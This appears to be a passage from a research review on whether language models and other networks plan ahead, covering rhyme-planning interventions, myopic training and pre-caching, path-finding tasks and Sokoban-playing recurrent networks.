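The circuit behind these rhymes involves little preparation. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It made little use of the rhyme when it began the second line. About halfway through that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads copied features for the sound of "stayed", which eventually promoted "laid".

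Interventions support this account. In all but the smallest model, suppressing the features that represent the approaching end of a line reduced correct rhymes to below 20% in couplets the models had previously rhymed. Activating these features early made the rhyme appear more than two tokens too soon. The models seem to retrieve the required sound when the rhyme is due.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and activated those of another rhyme. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line and had the steered model complete each. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have used that rhyme more often there than in the original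 line, but the rates were about the same. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but not backward in couplets.

This negative result has some limits. The automatic rule for finding sound features missed many of them, so the intervention only partly replaced the rhyme. In the two largest models, the results also leaned slightly in the direction backward planning predicts.

The researchers noticed that a few couplets did involve features for a specific upcoming word, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories, then checked whether the target word appeared, whether the text made sense up to that word, and whether the words before it had changed to suit it. In one story, a girl originally saw a cat and followed it, but after the boost she saw "a cat in the night".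 Boosting a feature for "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models adapted the earlier words more often, but at most 10% of outputs met all three requirements, even at 14 billion parameters. Because these phrases are short, they suggest planning over a few words at most.

Another test asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, with no rhyme or agreement to prepare for. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the output switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The model could still see the rest of the original prompt, so it may have used that to choose the original animal again. The sentences also did little to prepare for their animals. In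 "small, curious fox", for example, the adjectives fit a rabbit equally well.

### The line break in three model families

Ma and Rui tested whether models move rhyme information to the line break, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word in all three families. In Gemma-3, their advantage over probes at the first token of the second line rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clearly above zero in the largest models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

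They then used patching to find where the models depend on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first ends with the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the second is the same except that "fear" replaces "fright". The researchers copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". One patched run continued "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five such pairs, with 20 continuations each. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the new rhyme after they patched every layer at one position.

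| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to patching at the line break, and patching one layer at a time shows where in its 62 layers this effect appears. In the early layers, patching the rhyme word works well and patching the line break has no effect. Around layer 30, the effect at the rhyme word falls sharply while the effect at the line break rises, reaching 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Patching the rhyme word before the handoff also changes what the model copies to the line break, but afterwards the copy is already in place and the patch comes too late to change it.

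To find the heads that make the copy, the researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. The top three attend almost only to the rhyme word, but patching them had almost no effect on the rhyme. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

A stricter version isolated the route from the rhyme word through these heads. It has two stages:

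1. Run the model on the "fright" line, replace only the activations at "fright" with those for "fear", and record what the five heads then write at the line break.
2. Run the "fright" line again without that replacement, but insert the recorded outputs at the line break.

Patching the five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer produced it 63% of the time, so the five heads account for about 90% of that effect (57/63). Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, nor did patching MLPs at the line break. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, which varied a good deal.

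Patching shows that Gemma-3-27B tends to follow the information at the line break when it conflicts with the rhyme word. But the model can also do without that copy, since it still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break alone. Ma and Rui also did not test whether the handoff affects the words in the middle of the line, so they located information about the required rhyme but did not establish backward planning.

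### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues look for planning without fixing in advance how many tokens ahead the goal lies. They count a sparse feature as evidence of planning if it promotes a later token (future-token encoding) and if suppressing it early changes the tokens in between and removes the later one (precursor influence). If a feature meets only the first criterion and matters just before the token it promotes, they count it as improvisation.

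They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, with and without instruction training. On the "grab it" couplet, the instruction-trained model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word, where sounds and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab" seem to have jointly selected it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given almost the same prompt, prepared its ending at the line break.

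The researchers took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-trained model solves, and classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation and the other 36 as neither. Similar tasks fell into different groups, and the model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

The most convincing example comes from a task that asks for the largest number one can form from a list of digits. The model's solution begins with `digits.sort()`. Just before the model writes `digits`, a feature in a middle layer promotes "sort", which doesn't appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model instead wrote `max_num = 0` and a loop that finds the largest single digit, which is valid code but solves the wrong problem. This looks like planning, although "sort" comes only two tokens after `digits`, the first word that changed.

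Another example is much weaker. The researchers say that, given the prompt "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model had already planned the "2" in the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 at the word "find". But at "find", a causal model has not yet read "nth tetrahedral number", so the feature there can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it may have disturbed the model in a way that happened to change the program. Because the method searches tens of thousands of features and tries several steering strengths, it needs a comparison with equally strong suppression of unrelated features, which the paper does not report.

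The version without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures were distributed randomly across the 24 tasks, all six would be planning tasks about 1% of the time. However, the planning tasks may simply be harder.

When this version attempted the tetrahedral formula, it had features promoting both "2" and a minus sign, and the minus sign led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign gave the correct one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines plans the model could already form. The result is also compatible with two competing heuristics, one of which instruction training weakened.

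### How the conflicting claims fit together

Maar and colleagues agree that planning is weaker in smaller models, but they count weaker effects as planning.

| Study | Goal | Place of intervention | Test of the words before the goal | Smallest model that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme family or a noun | At or near the end of the first line or question | Lead back to the rhyme more often than chance, or change the article | 1B |
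| Hanna and Ameisen | A noun, a number or a rhyme sound | End of the prompt or first line | Suit the goal better | 8B to 14B for reliable agreement, none for couplets |
| Ma and Rui | The rhyme of another line | Rhyme word and line break, separately | None | 27B at the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | One particular token | Any earlier position | Change when the feature is suppressed | 2B on some code |

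Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui largely agree on the position of the rhyme information. Both could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line in most of the models they tested, and both found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, the only other model with such an effect. That last word is a causally active planning site in most models under Ma and Rui's definition, so their negative results concern only the line break.

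The choice between steering and patching doesn't explain the different conclusions either. Ma and Rui also tried steering and, as with patching, found a handoff in Gemma-3-27B and no effect at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Steering did have a stronger effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, compared with 63% for patching. The multiplier of 1.5, which both groups used, may explain the stronger effect.

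The evidence conflicts most sharply on whether the words before the rhyme set it up. In the couplet about a brick house, steering replaced "every trick" with "sun and rain", which shows that the answer can depend on the measure used.

Maar and colleagues remove the first line, stop steering and ask the model for the last word, while Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering. The following percentages are invented for illustration.

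| Words before the ending | New rhyme, first line removed and no steering | New rhyme, first line kept and steering on |
|---|---|---|
| "And stood for years, enduring every" | 5% | 70% |
| "And stood for years, enduring sun and" | 90% | 70% |

In the first test, the words "sun and" make a large difference because they are the only clue to the rhyme. In the second, the model already has the new sound from the steered first line, so it can finish even the original version with "every strain". Maar and colleagues would find backward planning, and Hanna and Ameisen would not. Both would be right about what they measured, because the steered words carry information about the new rhyme but the model doesn't need them to reach it. The two versions differ only at the end, so the first result would not show that the model planned the whole line.

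The results on articles are also compatible. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering towards a noun shifts the choice of article, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured how often unsteered models choose "an" when they should. A small model may have a connection from noun to article that steering can strengthen, yet still wrongly write "a" without steering. The mid-sized Qwen-3 models fit this description, since they improved when the researchers boosted the noun's features.

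Model family can matter as much as size. When Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word, they redirected a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters slightly more often than a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. A threshold measured in one family, such as 14 billion parameters for "an" in Qwen3, may not apply to another.

### Open disagreements and how to test them

Studies reach different conclusions about how early in a line small models begin to prepare for a rhyme. Researchers could settle this by giving the same models the same first lines and steering all of them at the rhyme word. They would cut the steered and unsteered second lines at several points, from one word before the end to near the beginning. They would then remove the first line, stop steering and compare the probabilities the model gives the old and new rhymes after each truncated line. If the probabilities differ only when one or two words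 are missing, the model prepares short phrases. A difference in lines cut near the beginning would support planning of the whole line.

Steering gives the model a goal, so the experiment should also include a condition that removes the rhyme information without adding another rhyme. If the model normally prepares for its rhymes, its lines should then lead to the original rhyme less often, even after researchers control for the first line's subject.

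It is also unclear why the handoff appears where it does. Size alone can't explain it, since Gemma 2 9B responds at the line break and Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them, but every size of Gemma-3 separates them and only the largest shows the effect. To find the cause, researchers would have to train models that differ in one respect at a time. A simpler experiment could test whether the handoff helps with planning. Researchers could cut the five heads' links to the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B and check whether the words before the rhyme suit it less well.

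Two studies also got different results on whether a verb can change the number a model writes after it. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B never wrote "1" when they supplied "is" without steering, so they ruled out the verb as the cause of the wrong number under steering. In Hanna and Ameisen's similar task, however, Qwen-3 14B and 32B tended to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is", so the same control would not rule out the verb in those models. The prompts also differed, and running both sets on both model families would show whether the wording or the model is responsible.

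## Experiments that control what the network is trained to do

Interventions on a trained model can show that a rhyme depends on activations at an earlier position, but not why training put that information there. To find out why, several groups have trained their own networks and varied the training signal or the task.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a network holds information that helps with later tokens. Either training rewarded the network for preparing that information in advance (pre-caching), or the information already helps predict the next token and later positions reuse it (breadcrumbs). In an example of breadcrumbs, information about New York helps predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", and then "York".

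Pre-caching can arise because of the way training assigns credit. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the total loss, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as the network uses them at position i. Later positions can read from position i, so its share of the gradient is

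∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The term before the plus sign trains the network to predict the token right after position i. The sum trains it to leave information at position i that helps with later predictions.

In myopic training, later positions can still read earlier activations, but errors at later positions no longer affect how the network learns to compute those activations. A myopic network can therefore benefit from breadcrumbs, but training does not reward it for pre-caching. Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the difference in loss between the best myopic network and the best ordinary one.

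They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is x_n. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10x_n) in its first layer as each number arrives, then adding up the ten previous sines in its second layer when the switch is on. The sine of a number never helps with the output at that number's own position. If the network didn't compute the sines in advance, it would have to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in a single layer.

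The table shows the error divided by p. A network that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

Linear probes recovered sin(10x_n) from the ordinary network's activations after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from x_n, since x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear relationship. When p is 0.01, about 90% of the sines never contribute to an output (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), but the network still learned to compute them. Transformers can therefore learn to compute a value in advance even when later outputs will probably not use it.

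### The myopia gap in language

Wu and colleagues then trained networks with the architecture of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 4.6 million text sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network retained about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text (1.93 of 2.05).

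A small gap shows that a network can do almost as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary network might still pre-cache a lot and predict the next token less well as a result. To check this, the researchers trained another network to predict only the next token while reading the past activations of the finished ordinary network. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary network only slightly worse at next-token prediction. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size mostly leave breadcrumbs.

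They also compared the two kinds of training on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. This agrees with the evidence that larger models plan more, but it is less direct than the GPT-2 result because the researchers started from models that had already had ordinary training. The myopic versions may have kept some of their earlier pre-caching, or may not have been trained long enough to adapt to losing it.

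The average loss is also a poor measure of planning that helps on only a few tokens. If preparation lowered the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred, the average would fall by only 0.01, less than a tenth of the GPT-2 gap. A model could therefore plan its rhymes and still show almost no gap on general text.

Multiplication requires more computation than predicting most text, and the gap between the ordinary and myopic networks was large. With the GPT-2 architecture, the ordinary network multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic one. The researchers also padded five-digit numbers with extra zeros. Predicting the next zero is trivial, so a network can use its computation at those positions to work on the answer. The ordinary network became more accurate with more padding, whereas the myopic network's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit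 problems fell from 39% to 5%.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared training signals

A third possible explanation is that a network learns to compute something at positions where it is useful and then computes it at other positions too, because it uses the same weights at every position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing and measure how much it contributes.

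They choose one activation vector, at position i after a given layer, and compute the gradient twice. The second time, they treat the vector as a constant, so that no training signal can pass through it. If L_j is the ordinary loss at position j and L_j^stop is the loss with the vector held constant, the gradient has three parts:

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^stop

pre-cached = Σ_{j>i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^stop)

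shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^stop

Adding the parts together cancels the "stop" terms and leaves the full gradient Σ_j ∇L_j. The direct part reflects how the vector affects the next prediction, and the pre-cached part reflects how it affects later ones. The shared part does not pass through the vector, but it changes the weights that compute the vector.

To find out which part of the gradient produced a feature, the researchers train a network, fit a probe for the feature, and repeat the training with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far each part of the gradient moves the activation towards the value that the probe reads in the finished network. They add up these measurements over all steps to get each part's influence on the feature.

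One of their test tasks shows that pre-caching does not require representing the future. The network reads ten random letters and must then output the letter that most often followed "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this if each position records whether the previous letter was "A" and a later position counts the marked letters. The record does not help predict the next random letter, so the network needs the pre-cached signal to learn the full circuit. Ordinary networks got the first answer right at least 99% of the time on average, and myopic ones 76%. But the record describes only the past, so a large myopia gap shows that a network prepares information for later use, which is a weaker claim than look-ahead or planning.

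### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues applied the method to a six-layer OthelloGPT trained on random games. They classified an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change which next moves are legal, and as useless otherwise. Linear probes of the kind earlier studies used to read OthelloGPT's board recovered both kinds of square but did better on the useful ones, especially in later layers.

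The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the signal. A positive value means the part helped the network learn to represent the square.

| Training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

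The direct influence could be zero for useless squares, so the need to predict the next move does not explain why the network represents them. The pre-cached signal contributes a little, and the shared signal probably contributes more. This makes sense because a disc that is irrelevant on this turn may determine a legal move a few turns later, and the network uses the same weights for both turns. The exact values are less certain because they come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

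Vafa and colleagues found that OthelloGPT is least reliable at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the missing direct signal. So although random play gives the network no reason to look ahead to particular moves, the network does benefit from tracking discs that will matter later.

### Stories and a larger language model

The researchers also trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap of 0.76, so the ordinary models gave the correct token about twice the probability, on a geometric average. This gap is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, a far larger model, so size alone does not determine the gap. The data and the length of training also differed from the GPT-2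 experiment, and part of the gap may exist because myopic models learn more slowly.

Probes read parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones, and the direct signal contributed most to these features. The exception was a feature for how far into the story an excerpt comes, which the model has to infer from the content. In the middle layers, the pre-cached signal contributed more to this feature than the direct signal. This feature could help the model write a coherent story, but it describes the story's present state, not a future event.

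Retraining a large model twice would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance from the finished model. They removed one sparse feature at a time at one position and measured how much the predictions changed there and over the following tokens. Their measure is

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next-token prediction)

A high Q suggests a pre-cached feature, and a low Q suggests a direct one. Among the 14,565 features analysed, one for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, and one for class and method definitions in code had a Q of about 13,700. Features related to code or the structure of text were unusually common at both extremes of Q.

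Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-cached features made later tokens predictable, the maps should have relied most on features with a high Q. Instead, the maps tended to rely on features with a low Q. The researchers call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead in language models does not come from implicit planning.

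### Does the breadcrumbs account fit the rhyme results?

The Gemma result explains well why simple decoders can predict future tokens in ordinary text. A linear map trained on such text will mostly learn topics and common phrases such as "New York City". But the conclusion about planning is too broad, because features for planned words may be rare and active only at particular points in the text. A handful of them would hardly affect a correlation across thousands of features.

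The causal rhyme experiments found effects that the correlation can miss. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, both the ending of the next line and the words before it changed. A representation of "rabbit" should help very little in predicting "His", the first word after the line break, so these features are difficult to explain as breadcrumbs. The same is true of the information about the required rhyme that Gemma-3-27B copies to the line break, which affects the rhyme many tokens later.

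The evidence from Gemma 2 2B conflicts much less with the breadcrumbs account. Jacopin found, as did Nainani and colleagues, that rhyme features in this model mattered only immediately before the rhyme, where they would help predict the next token directly. Nainani and colleagues did find some planning in code, where Rofin and colleagues found many of their high-Q features. The two sets of results may therefore differ mainly because they concern different models and kinds of text.

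However, the rhyme experiments don't prove that pre-caching produced the plans. They only show what the finished model does, and circuit sharing could have the same result. A model might learn features for "rabbit" because they help it predict that word from the position just before it, and the same weights might then activate those features at the line break. One could test this by training two models on verse, identical except that one is trained myopically, and intervening at the line break in both. If both models learned to rhyme but the intervention changed only the ordinary model's rhymes, that would be good evidence for pre-caching.

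### Working backwards through a tree

Artificial tasks with known solutions let researchers check which future steps a network computes. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a small transformer to find paths through trees. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It has six layers with one attention head each and solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

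A smaller tree might have the connections A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, E→F and E→G. If the root is A and the goal is F, the correct path is A, B, E, F. At A, the network has to choose between B and C, neither of which is directly connected to the goal. Searching forwards, it would have to try both branches. Searching backwards from the goal is easier because every node except the root has exactly one parent.

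The network does this with what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. The first layer stores each connection at the position of its lower node and copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer then moves up one level:

| Layer | Connection found | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | F, the goal |
| 2 | E→F | E |
| 3 | B→E | B |
| 4 | A→B | A, the current node |

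The network has now traced the path back to A and outputs B. It has represented E and F before outputting them and used them to choose B, so this is look-ahead. It is not search, because the backward route never branches and the network doesn't need to compare alternatives.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree. For the head in layer 3, for example, the two trees had the same node two levels above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five connections, the network kept nearly all of its performance after these replacements. This is unusually strong evidence about the algorithm, although the researchers analysed only inputs that listed the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards.

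The network's six layers let it trace at most five steps back from the goal. On longer paths, it also traces shorter sections from other nodes. It stores these sections at positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them. Disrupting the stored sections had almost no effect on paths of up to five connections but a clear effect on longer ones.

In its last two layers, the network also uses a heuristic. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a dead end can't lead to a distant goal. This small network, trained on a single task, thus combines a general procedure with a heuristic. A model can get around the depth limit on its internal computation by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write the path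 from the goal to the root before reversing it.

### A path task that ordinary training fails to teach

Success on trees does not mean that next-token training always finds such a solution. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a path task that looks even simpler. Several separate arms extend from a start node, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. With two arms, the connections might be S→A→B→C and S→X→Y→Z. If the goal is C, the network should output S, A, B, C.

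The network could solve this by tracing the path back from C. But ordinary training uses teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier tokens when it learns to predict the next one. To predict B, it receives S and A, so it only has to find the connection that begins with A. It can predict C from B in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

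Only the choice of A requires the network to use the goal. Once the network has learned the shortcut, training on the other nodes no longer helps it learn to trace the path backwards. Choosing A is also hard to learn because the network has to get every backward step right. If one step is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so training doesn't favor a partly correct procedure. If the network had ten possible operations for each of five steps, it would have to find the right combination among 100,000.

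Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 examples. All three fitted the training data but did no better than guessing on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with five arms, for example, they found the correct path about 20% of the time. To confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them the first step along a random arm. The networks then followed that arm to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal.

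Two changes to the training support this explanation. Even networks trained from scratch learned the task much better when they had to output the path in reverse, from goal to start. The researchers also replaced the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones, so the networks had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Most networks then could not even fit the training data, but on some easier graphs they learned the full solution. They learned the nodes near the goal first, as one would expect if they worked backwards. Transformers can therefore represent the solution, even though ordinary training may fail to find it.

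The tree task was probably easier to learn because it provides examples of increasing difficulty. At each fork on the path, the network must use the goal to choose a branch, and for a fork just above the goal this takes only one or two backward steps. A network can learn these easy forks first and then extend the procedure. In the path task with separate arms, the only choice is always at the end farthest from the goal. Neither study tested this explanation, but adding forks to the arms could test it.

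Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that similar shortcuts affect story writing, where a model may learn to write an ending that follows from the backstory without learning to choose a backstory that prepares for the ending. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) rightly describes the extension to more complex planning tasks as a conjecture. The failure also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude from their own path-finding models that ordinary next-token training can produce non-myopic computation when the task demands it.

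### Training networks to look ahead

Developers can also reward look-ahead explicitly. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces latent look-ahead training. Before outputting a token at selected positions, the network feeds its final activation vector back in as an additional input, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Training requires each extra vector to predict a different one of the next tokens in the correct answer. The vectors can exchange information in both directions, so the prediction of a later token can change the prediction of an earlier one. The network then outputs only the next token.

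Sudoku shows why this could help. Suppose the first empty cell in a row could contain 1 or 3, while a later cell in that row can contain only 3. A network that computes the later cell first can rule out 3 for the first cell, which leaves 1.

Noci and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with a network that receives "pause" tokens, which allow it more computation but don't train it on future tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

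| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (logic questions) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The comparison with pause tokens suggests that extra positions alone do not explain the improvement. But each extra vector depends on the previous ones, so the new method also adds sequential computation, and the gain may not come only from training on future tokens. The method also requires several passes through the network before it outputs a token, so it shows how developers can encourage look-ahead but is not evidence that ordinary models look ahead within a single pass.

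### When ordinary training rewards look-ahead

Training most clearly rewards looking ahead when the best current output depends on a later step. Leela's best move may depend on a rook move two turns later, the choice of "an" depends on the later word "accountant", and the first step through a tree depends on the route to the goal. In each case, the direct signal can teach a network to look ahead. Leela outputs only one move distribution per position, so its policy training has no later tokens to prepare for. Evidence that a language model does little pre-caching is therefore not evidence that it doesn't look ahead.

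Pre-caching is worthwhile when a later output requires more computation than the network can do at that step, as in the sine task and in multiplication. Retrieving the sound of an earlier word requires much less. In Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen-3 models, attention heads mostly retrieved the sound near the end of the second line, when the rhyme was due, so preparing it in advance was largely unnecessary.

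Choosing the rhyme word early could still help a model predict the middle of the line, because human poets often choose those words with the ending in mind. The benefit is probably small for most words. In training, the model also sees the correct earlier words when it predicts the rhyme, and these may make the ending easy to guess, much as the earlier nodes reveal the next one in the path task. This could explain why signs of rhyme planning are weak in small models and clearer in some large ones, which may have learned most of the easier patterns.

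## Recurrent networks that play Sokoban

Working out later steps is much more useful to a network in Sokoban than in predicting most ordinary text. In this puzzle game, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box in a narrow corridor can cut the player off from the rest of the level. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves. The standard levels have an open area of up to 8×8 squares with four boxes and four targets. A program generates them at random, and researchers test networks on levels that weren't used in training.

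### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced a network for such puzzles called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal state and updates it repeatedly with the same weights. It is also convolutional, so its state has the same layout as the board, and each square's next state depends on the current states of that square and its neighbours. The version that later studies examine most has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel stores one number per square.

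This version, DRC(3,3), runs through its three layers three times before every action. Each run is a tick. If f stands for one tick, i_t for the encoded board at step t and s for the internal state, then

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

The network performs nine layers of computation per action. It carries its state over from one action to the next, so it can continue working on a partly finished plan.

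Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives rewards. Finishing a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing it off again costs 1, and every step has a small cost. In simplified form, training changes the weights in the direction

(G_t − v_t) ∇ ln π(a_t)

where π(a_t) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, G_t is the total reward from that step onwards (with later rewards discounted), and v_t is the network's own estimate of that total. If an early push leads to a finished level, training makes the push more likely, although the main reward arrives dozens of steps later. The method is "model-free" because the network has no simulator of the game to consult and no built-in search program. If it plans, it must have learned to do so.

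### Better play with more time

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the new levels. A large ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrence, solved 96%, and I2A, a network designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%. A recurrent network without the spatial layout solved only 74%, so recurrence alone does not explain the DRC's success. When Guez and colleagues tested the DRC on levels with more boxes than it had trained on, up to seven in total, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

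They then gave the trained network extra time by forcing the player to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, but the network kept updating its state. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about five percentage points. A simple recurrent network without the spatial layout did not improve.

Guez and colleagues deliberately define planning by a network's behaviour, namely that it generalises well, learns efficiently and does better with more time. The gain from thinking steps fits a network that extends a plan tick by tick. But a network that relies on heuristics might also need several ticks to combine information from distant parts of the board, so we can't tell from the behaviour which of these the network is doing.

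### Two facts about every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the DRC's internal state. They count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. They trained a DRC(3,3) on 250 million steps and tested whether it represents two facts about each square:

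- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never".

If a box goes two squares right and then one square down, the first two squares on its route have the label "right", the third has the label "down", and squares that no box will leave again have the label "never". Together, the labels map the route. They depend on what the network does later in the level, so the researchers could assign them only after the network had finished the level.

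Their smallest linear probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and predicts one of the five labels. Because most squares are labeled "never", a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting that label. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels.

These probes did far better than probes on the raw board, for both facts and in all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input helped a great deal on the raw board but hardly at all on the network's state, so the network seems to store the direction for each square at that square. But the raw-board probes are a fairly weak control, because a linear probe on at most nine squares cannot compute a route.

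Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained similar probes on all three layers of their own DRC(3,3) and tested them on the hardest standard levels (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for the player's directions. The box probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This range is far longer than that of the decoders for language models or chess, although a box keeps the same label for as long as it stands still.

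### How one plan changes

Bush and colleagues also decoded the box directions after each tick to see how a plan forms. In one hand-made level, a short route leads from a box at the upper left down into a corridor, then right along it to the central target. After the first tick, the decoded directions follow this route.

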